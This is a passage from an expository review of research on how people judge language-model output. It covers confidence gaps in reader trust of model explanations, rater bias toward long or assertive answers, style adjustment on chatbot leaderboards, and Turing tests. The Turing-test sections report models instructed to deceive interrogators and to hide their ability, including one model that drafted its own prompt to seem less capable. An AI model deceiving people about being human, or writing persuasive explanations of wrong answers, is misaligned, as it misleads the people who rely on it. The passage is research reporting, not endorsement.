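The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that ranges from school subjects to professional exams. They gave short-answer trivia questions to a third model, the smaller GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o.

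A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the team used these probabilities to measure the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to one, and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence in its answer. Trivia questions have no fixed list of options, so the team showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two replies.

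They then picked about 350 questions for each model so that low and high confidence were both well represented. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 of these questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the paper's illustrative example, the correct answer is A, but the model has a confidence of 0.46 in answer C, and a reader who sees its explanation puts the probability that C is correct at 0.95.

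The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own internal confidence in them. Calibration itself is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right, so Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap by working out how badly calibrated each side was. They sorted answers into bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaged the differences:

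calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. The calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's error.

They also measured a discrimination gap, which is the model's discrimination score minus the readers' score. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

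An invented example shows how the two gaps differ. A model answers 20 questions, ten with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.5. It gets eight of the first ten right and five of the second ten, so its calibration error is 0.1 for the first group and zero for the second, which averages to 0.05. A reader finds all 20 explanations equally convincing and gives every answer a 0.85 chance of being right. Only 13 of the 20 answers, or 65 percent, are right, so the reader's calibration error is 0.20. The calibration gap is the difference between the two errors, 0.15.

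Pairing each of the 13 right answers with each of the 7 wrong ones gives 91 pairs for measuring discrimination. The model has more confidence in the right answer in 40 pairs, equal confidence in 41 and less in 10. Counting ties as half, its score is 60.5/91, or 0.66. The reader gave every answer the same rating and so scores 0.50, making the discrimination gap 0.16.

The real gaps for GPT-3.5 were almost the same size, at 0.160 and 0.162.

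| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers of the multiple-choice explanations were mostly overconfident. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only 0.024, even though the model tended to underrate its own answers and at least half of the readers' error was overconfidence. The discrimination gap was large for all three models and largest for GPT-4o mini. Readers did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's own probabilities were useful for distinguishing them.

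The discrimination gap is also more likely than overconfidence to persist as models improve. Overconfidence depends on how often a model is right, and the choice of questions lowered that rate. GPT-4o mini answered 85 percent of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63 percent of those in the experiment. A reader who was 80 percent confident in every answer would be overconfident on the experiment's questions and slightly underconfident on the larger sample, but no better at spotting mistakes.

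The experiment may overstate how misleading ordinary chatbot answers are. Its standard instruction told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, which encourages the model to defend it. A model answering an open question might show more doubt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it will produce text that supports it.

### Longer explanations

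In a second experiment with 179 new participants, the same team varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave the answer and the model's confidence level but no reasons.

People had more confidence in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, and the team's analysis favoured no real difference. This is surprising, because an explanation should give a careful reader something to check, but most participants probably knew too little to check it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they went with the model's 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent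 of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

These three models are now out of date. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a related test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and could earn a bonus for judging them correctly. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

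Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures suggest that the full reasoning helped a little. People who saw only answers accepted 61 percent of the right ones, while people who saw the reasoning accepted 76 percent. The published totals imply that both groups accepted about 54 percent of the wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against accepted about 47 percent of the wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, these comparisons are suggestive at best. But even the most accurate groups judged only 60 percent of answers correctly, where guessing would give 50, so readers still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones with at least one reasoning model.

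### What raters reward

A confident tone can hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed errors in general, and they missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

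Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each answer, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Of the faults the team examined, refusing to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors, which take more effort to notice than refusals, lowered them much less.

These results come from 2023 models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) still cites them as its evidence that assertive answers seem more factual than they are. It also cites research in which raters favoured answers that agreed with their own views.

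*RSI Arena* (2026) is a newer test of the preference for length. People chose between two answers, and the longer one won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. Its share rose from 57 percent when the two were nearly equal in length to 81 percent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of this preference is surely reasonable, because a longer answer can be more complete. Voters' ratings of ten models also correlated at 0.73 with the models' progress on benchmarks, so they weren't ignoring ability.

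*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared answers of different quality on 30 tasks, and the better answers were nearly always longer. Always picking the longer answer would have identified the better one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, while human judges did so in 66.9 percent. Length may have influenced the judges, but they did not consistently choose the longer answer.

### How ranking sites adjust for style

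Public rankings of chatbots rely on votes like these. On Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one model beats another depend on the difference between their scores. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation:

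log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + Σ (weight × style difference)

The style differences are in length, headers, bold text and lists. The length difference is (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (small pieces of text) therefore gives a difference of only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. A regression estimates the models' scores and the weights on the style differences together, so a win raises a model's score less if its style would predict that win.

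Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment for both, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and tone to the factors analyzed. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time.

Developers can take advantage of such preferences. In April 2025, LMArena disclosed that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. That version was among the models that fell on the leaderboard when LMArena controlled for tone.

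Other sites have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. But the right correction depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to unadjusted scores for search in August 2025 after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

The largest recent test uses Compar:IA, a French government site that adjusts for style by default. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.3. After accounting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer, they found that one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11 percent, and the same increase in length raised them by 8 percent. Varied vocabulary had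 the largest clear effect, at 17 percent, while ease of reading added little.

These effects are small for any one vote: an 11 percent rise in the odds turns an even contest into a win rate of about 52.6 percent. The estimates were much larger when the analysis left out the models' identities, which suggests that some of the raw advantage of heavily formatted answers comes from the models that tend to write them. Even small effects can change a model's rank substantially when many models are close together. On the site's live ranking in July 2026, switching on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

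Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes, and found no sign that adjusting for style brings a ranking closer to the true order of ability. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with a broad index of capabilities, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.703, and the ranking adjusted for every feature at 0.635. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. If good models also tend to organise their answers well, removing the effect of style removes some information about quality along with the bias. Separating the two would take an experiment that varies an answer's presentation but not its content.

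### Hedging as a remedy

A more direct remedy is to make the wording reflect how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment also varied the certainty expressed in the model's explanations, which began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty.

The team then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they assigned the cautious wording to answers with confidence of 0.65 or less and the confident wording to answers above 0.75. They kept only the judgments in which a participant had happened to see the matching version. Discrimination across the three models rose from about 0.60 to between 0.65 and 0.69, and readers' calibration error fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Choosing the cut-offs to fit the same data makes the improvement look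 somewhat larger than it is. But when the team averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was still 0.649, up from 0.589 with the default explanations.

In the invented example above, if the model hedges on the ten answers in which it has a confidence of 0.5, the reader might lower those ratings to 0.55. The reader would then be off by 0.05 on both sets of answers, matching the model in both calibration and discrimination. A general warning about mistakes can correct overconfidence without showing the reader which answers to doubt. If such a warning leads the reader to lower all 20 ratings to 0.65, the reader's calibration error disappears, because 65 percent of the answers are right, but discrimination stays at 0.50.

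Matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Outside an experiment they could have looked up the answer, but whether people do so is a question about reliance.

Researchers have since tried to make models hedge accurately. *MetaFaith* (2025) proposes a method for matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, and cites earlier work that found only a weak relation between the two in GPT-4o. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.523 before additional training and by 0.045 afterward. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, but the size of the change suggests that overconfident wording is not a fixed property of language models.

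Human ratings may discourage models from hedging. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment gave cautious answers the lowest quality ratings. The models that wrote those answers were cautious about everything, so raters might be more forgiving of a model that hedged only when it had reason to. Still, Hosking and colleagues found some early evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than other models whose answers raters considered equally good.

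## What does a Turing test show about judgments of intelligence?

Readers in most of the fluency experiments knew that a machine had written the text, but the judge in a Turing test has to work out which of two partners is the machine. People have long considered a machine that escapes detection to be intelligent. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that was easier to settle. He thought that relying on how people ordinarily use those words would mean answering the question with a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd.

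In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The machine is therefore measured against how often men fool the interrogator by pretending to be women.

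Most later researchers chose a different pass mark. A popular one comes from Turing's prediction, in the same paper, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that this was a forecast, not a criterion. They also ran the original game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where 16 of 37 interrogators correctly identified the woman. To do as well as the men in those games, a machine would have to fool interrogators 57 percent of the time, though with only 37 games the men's true rate could easily be 50 percent.

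Turing thought the game was relevant to intelligence because the interrogator can ask about almost anything. A machine that couldn't do sums or discuss a poem would eventually be found out. His reasoning relies on the assumption that speech reveals ability, with the safeguard that the judge picks the topics. The test works only if judges ask about such things and take the better answer as the sign of a person.

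### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the best-known Turing test of language models, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They ran two studies and preregistered both, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand. One study used 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, and the other 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

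Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to send messages of up to 300 characters to a person and a program. After at most five minutes, the interrogator judged which one was human and gave a confidence level and a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages, so a typical interrogator based this judgment on about four replies from each witness.

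In a simpler two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. A judge who calls every witness human will be fooled by every machine. With two witnesses, the judge has to choose which one is human, so that habit makes no difference, and a judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine half the time.

Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B two kinds of instructions. The basic instructions told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules of the game and some recent news. The other version added a persona prompt to write as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o had only the basic instructions. The sixth witness was ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s.

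A model passed if interrogators picked it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, and if they could reliably identify ELIZA as a machine. The ELIZA condition was needed because interrogators who paid no attention would also pick the machine half the time.

| Witness | Chosen as the human, overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
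| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Both models passed in both groups when they had the persona prompt. Without it, both failed with the undergraduates, while the Prolific results were too close to 50 percent to tell whether they passed.

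Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected if they couldn't tell it from the human witnesses. They evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never beat people at being human, and that an experiment where one does has gone wrong. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a short chat, so a good imitator could seem more human than most of them. Their reply seems right, but it means that their test measured how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

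### Human verdicts and ability

ELIZA fooled interrogators about as often as GPT-4o did, and GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do reliably better than ELIZA in either group. Both GPT models could do far more than ELIZA, but this made little or no difference to how often interrogators judged them human.

The persona prompt raised the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human from 36 to 73 percent, without improving the model's knowledge about the world or its ability to reason. If "human" verdicts tracked ability, the rate would have changed a lot in the first comparison and hardly at all in this one.

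Ability still matters for a high score. Telling ELIZA to act like an introverted teenager wouldn't have helped, because it can't follow instructions. A model has to understand the part, keep it up under questioning, and seem more human than the real person about half the time. Jones and Bergen argue on these grounds that simple tricks can't fully explain a pass. A low score is much harder to interpret, because an interrogator who correctly identifies GPT-4o as the machine may well think it more intelligent than the person.

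ELIZA's results also show that the popular 70 percent threshold is easy to meet. Prolific interrogators chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human in 20 of 73 games, so they were right 72.6 percent of the time. With two more mistakes, their accuracy would have fallen below 70 percent and ELIZA would have passed.

Some of those 20 interrogators were probably careless. But many people who chose ELIZA as the human explained that it didn't behave like an AI. One found it sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. They were comparing ELIZA with the polite, helpful chatbots they knew, and it passed for human partly because it conversed much worse than those chatbots.

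### What interrogators looked for

Few interrogators questioned witnesses in the way Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen sorted the questions into types, allowing several types per game. Interrogators made small talk about jobs or daily activities in 61 percent of games, and probed opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 percent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent.

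Their reasons followed the same pattern. The most common reasons were about linguistic style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase (27 percent), and the next most common were about how the conversation flowed (23 percent). Many people could report only a gut feeling. An earlier two-party experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, also found that style and social or emotional qualities mattered more to people's judgments than intelligence in the traditional sense.

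Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models learn from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love.

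Interrogators' verdicts tended to be correct when they were based on how directly a witness dealt with questions, since some programs kept replying with questions of their own. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance also tended to be correct. One interrogator wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Not knowing something makes a speaker seem less able in a conversation between two people, but here it made the witness seem human.

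So seeming too knowledgeable counted against a witness, at least with the interrogators who thought about knowledge. It is harder to say how much, because Jones and Bergen did not vary the witnesses' knowledge separately from their style. An experiment that did so would be easy enough to run. The people who write prompts for these tests seem sure that appearing too knowledgeable makes a witness less convincing. Temtsin and colleagues quote a prompt from an earlier test that told GPT-4 it was "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and "pretty bad at math". They compare it with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy at an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. Judges could excuse the chatbot's mistakes because of the boy's age and nationality.

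Bergen draws a similar conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He says the models won by making mistakes like a person's rather than by showing what they knew, and he thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. In 1950, the hard part of passing for human would have been arithmetic and chess. People now expect a machine to be good at both, and a judge with that expectation will treat a display of intelligence as a reason to suspect a machine.

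### Models that are told to deceive

The model has to lie in this game, while the human witness can be honest. One might therefore object that whoever wrote the model's instructions deserves some of the credit for a pass. Bergen partly concedes this, suggesting that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They described their planned experiment to it and asked it to suggest a prompt for passing as a person. The suggested prompt was largely about hiding ability. It described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 whose aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. It also allowed for forgotten details and changes of mind, and warned against "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly".

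The recipe worked, in that participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from a person's. In May 2026, 36 Finns each put written questions to another participant and to the model, compared the two answers, and said which came from the human. In their final assessments, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with judges in general being right about twice as often as they are wrong. However, the 178 judgments participants made along the way were similar, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

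Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail because Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. The judges seem to have reasoned the same way, and it misled them. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human in 23 judgments, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judgments based on language in general were also wrong more often than right. Judgments based on a respondent's memories, tastes or feelings did slightly better than chance, which partly conflicts with Jones and Bergen's finding that asking about human experiences was unhelpful.

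Language helps judges identify impostors when the impostors are people. Sociologists have used imitation games for two decades to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, and judges have been most accurate when they relied on language. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, had difficulty passing as majority Finns. People need years of living in a community to pick up its way of talking. Segersven and Henttonen reasonably regard this fluency as a form of expertise, and ChatGPT has evidently acquired a good deal of it. But a judge who hears a person use local slang correctly can also infer a childhood, friends and shared experience, and can't infer any of these when a model does the same.

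The software in the Finnish experiment made the model's task easier by instructing it to match the length of the other respondent's answer, so judges couldn't use length as a clue. That clue may have been useful, although length can also mislead.

### Longer and stricter tests

Critics suspect that models pass five-minute tests because interrogators run out of time. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study with 205 Prolific workers, in which games lasted fifteen minutes and conversations had a median of 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person in 59 percent of games and LLaMa in 56 percent. They chose ELIZA in 17 percent.

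Both models passed again, but the extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Among Prolific workers, the rate for LLaMa, the only language model in both the short and the long games, fell from 65 to 56 percent, though a drop of that size could be chance. If the drop is real, a conversation of an hour or more might bring the rate below half. Jones and Bergen leave testing this to future work.

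When Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, 36 of their 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, after 14 minutes on average. They suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed elsewhere. Their data offer little support for this, because the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and interrogators were right in all four games that ended within five minutes. Those games were probably the easy ones, though, since interrogators stopped when they had made up their minds. The Finnish games also had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges did no better than chance.

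The instructions are a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in up to two sentences, using formal language but making frequent grammatical errors, a style few students use in chat. GPT-4-Turbo was also older than the models that passed, and no one has run the same model with the same prompt under both sets of rules.

Rahimov and colleagues blame the design of the experiments more broadly. They object that Jones and Bergen had the same people play both roles, did not check that participants understood the instructions, and paid no bonus for being right. Nearly a quarter of interrogators also failed to spot ELIZA, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign that something was wrong with the test's setting. Their stricter test had a quiz, separate roles, and a bonus for both the interrogator and the human witness if the interrogator chose correctly. An off-the-shelf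 model failed this test but passed a simpler one.

The comparison can't show which changes mattered. The simple test lasted two minutes instead of five and had one chat window instead of two. The partner was also always a machine, so the results show how often people said "AI" but not whether they could tell an AI from a person. Still, the complaint about motivation is reasonable, and it applies to most of this research.

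Text is also the easiest medium for a machine to pass as human in. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly. Passing may also be harder in a group. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small experiment, put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where every participant judged the others, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

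### Experienced judges

Turing said in a 1952 broadcast that the interrogator "should not be expert" about machines. Temtsin and colleagues quote this remark and accordingly excluded computer science and philosophy students from that role. Their novice interrogators were right in 36 of 37 games, so judges evidently need no training to recognize a poor imitation.

Ordinary familiarity with chatbots may not be enough to detect a good imitation of a person. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots, and neither answer predicted accuracy in any of their three studies. Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus slang and places to have lunch. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they were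 more accurate with nearly every type of question.

Knowing the other person well seems likely to be a greater advantage. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built to imitate a member of the research team using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues acted as interrogators. They picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from guessing. The paper also cites an experiment in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. The imitations in that experiment fooled strangers far better than acquaintances.

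People can become very good at recognising machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, showed freelancers nonfiction articles of under a thousand words, half from American publications and half from language models. Four freelancers who never used models for writing recognised 57 percent of the machine-written articles but also mislabelled about half of the human-written ones, so they did barely better than chance. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five who often used models for writing recognised 93 percent of the machine-written articles and almost never mislabelled a human-written one.

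The majority vote of those five was wrong about only one article in 300, even though some of the articles came from a model instructed to sound human. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. They had learned to notice words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", along with formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The others suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and believed that people make fewer grammatical errors than machines, when in fact people make more.

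The group had only five people, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the first, who had done unusually well. The vote also obscures how poorly one member did with a newer model, o1-pro. This person recognised most articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, and none of those that o1-pro had written to sound human. Like the Finnish judges, this person had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

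These results don't necessarily conflict with Jones and Bergen's. An article gives readers hundreds of words to judge, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators usually saw about four short messages from a model playing a character. Frequent chatbot users may also read the output less closely than people who edit it for a living.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied the cues themselves, using what amounts to a lens-model analysis. They showed each of 3,824 people a single pair of answers, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Both answered a question about a short story involving something like irony or deception. Some people had to pick the machine's answer and others the human's.

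To find out which cues were valid, the team trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typos and punctuation. It identified the source correctly 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones but still easy to tell apart from them. People did much worse, judging by accuracy figures converted from the study's sensitivity scores. They picked the machine's answer correctly roughly 75 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 65 percent with GPT-5, and the human's answer about 71 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 55 percent with GPT-5. GPT-5, judging the same pairs, was right well over 80 percent of the time in both tasks.

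Part of the decline came from judges relying on an outdated cue. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges rightly associated length with the machine. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, but judges kept using length and made little use of punctuation and typos, which did distinguish the two. Frequent chatbot users had dropped length in favor of punctuation and typos, but only when asked to pick the machine's answer. They were no better than other judges at picking the human's answer, even though there were only two answers and identifying one identifies the other. They may have learned what chatbots sound like but nothing new about how people write.

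Zhao and colleagues used only answers that explained the story correctly, so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes. Even a judge who identified GPT-5 every time would therefore have learned nothing about which of the two writers understood the story better.

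## Do people expect models to find hard what humans find hard?

Interrogators in Turing tests rarely set their witnesses hard problems. Ordinary users routinely give chatbots hard problems, and they see them get some things right and others wrong. When a person answers, we judge their competence partly by which things they get wrong. A competent accountant may slip up on an obscure tax rule, but one who can't add up a column of figures is probably incompetent. That inference assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

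The projection of human difficulty is the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for a model, and what is easy for people is easy for it. People can make a similar mistake about one another. In an example from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), a listener hears a foreigner make basic grammar mistakes and concludes that the speaker is poorly educated, but the mistakes are only basic for someone who grew up with the language. The paper studied whether people reason about AI in the same way.

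### How much one failure should count

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with a model of how people judge performance in a single domain, such as mathematics. The judge assumes that the agent has an unknown level of ability and that each task has a known difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard.

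Suppose a judge starts with even odds that an agent is able. If able agents fail an easy task 2 percent of the time and weak agents 30 percent, one failure cuts the chance that the agent is able to 2/(2 + 30), or about 6 percent. On a harder task, where the failure rates are 20 and 40 percent, a failure cuts it only to 20/(20 + 40), or 33 percent. On a very hard task that able agents pass 50 percent of the time and weak agents 20 percent, a success raises the chance to 71 percent. A success on the easy task would raise it only to 58 percent, because most weak agents pass that task too.

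The judge also needs to know how hard each task is for the agent in question. With a person, the judge can go by how hard people find it. With a model, Dreyfuss and Raux assume that the judge mixes two things:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × the model's true difficulty

The weight λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that the judge starts from human difficulty and adjusts it using a vague impression of what is hard for the model. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ should be. If the impression has three times the variance of the starting guess, the best weight is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Someone who knows almost nothing about a model may therefore be right to rely on human difficulty, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. It still leads to wrong predictions wherever a task's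 difficulty for the model differs from its difficulty for people.

### Predicting a chatbot's mathematics

To find such a case, they collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to the end of high school. They gave the problems to adults on Prolific to measure how hard people found them, and then to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. Overall, ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly and people answered 67 percent correctly, but how hard people found a problem explained almost none of the variation in ChatGPT's results. ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

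In December 2023, 911 people each solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small payment for accuracy. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen human test-taker. Neither group knew about the other, and nobody mentioned difficulty to either.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
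| Predicted success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

People thus expected too much of ChatGPT on the easy problems and too little on the hard ones. Their predictions for ChatGPT fell by 3.2 percentage points for every ten points of human difficulty, only half as steeply as their predictions for a person. People may still have projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT almost completely, but credited it with more ability. They thought it was better at mathematics in general, and a very able agent should find even hard problems fairly easy. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-taker, predictions for that person fell by 3.5 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

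In the next part of the experiment, participants predicted the result on one hard problem, learned how the agent had done on a different problem, and then revised their prediction. Both groups revised in the direction the model implies. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on a problem that 87 percent of people fail raised the prediction for ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a problem that 7 percent fail. Difficulty mattered less for failures, as a failure on an easy problem lowered the prediction by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Among participants judging a person, the slope for failures was twice as steep.

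Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that failures had a weaker effect because people may also generalise directly between similar problems. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem. A failure on an easy problem implied low ability, but the problems were dissimilar, which would weaken the failure's effect on the prediction. After a success on a hard problem, both the implied ability and the similarity of the problems would raise the prediction.

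ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and the leading models of late 2026 make few mistakes on school mathematics, so the experiment is better evidence about the judges than about current models. The judges had no particular reason to think that the problems they found hard would also be hard for ChatGPT, but they predicted as if they would be.

### Delegating to "Morgan" or to a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people may keep projecting human difficulty onto a model even after watching it for a long time, because projection affects which tasks they give it. Suppose a manager who projects completely tries a model on hard tasks. If it beats the staff, the manager concludes that it is more able than they are, and therefore better at the easy tasks too, and hands over everything. If it does worse than the staff, the manager concludes that it is less able all round and stops using it. Such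 a manager never settles on using the model only for the tasks it does best, even when that would be most profitable. A manager who starts out pessimistic may never try the model, and so never see any evidence against that view.

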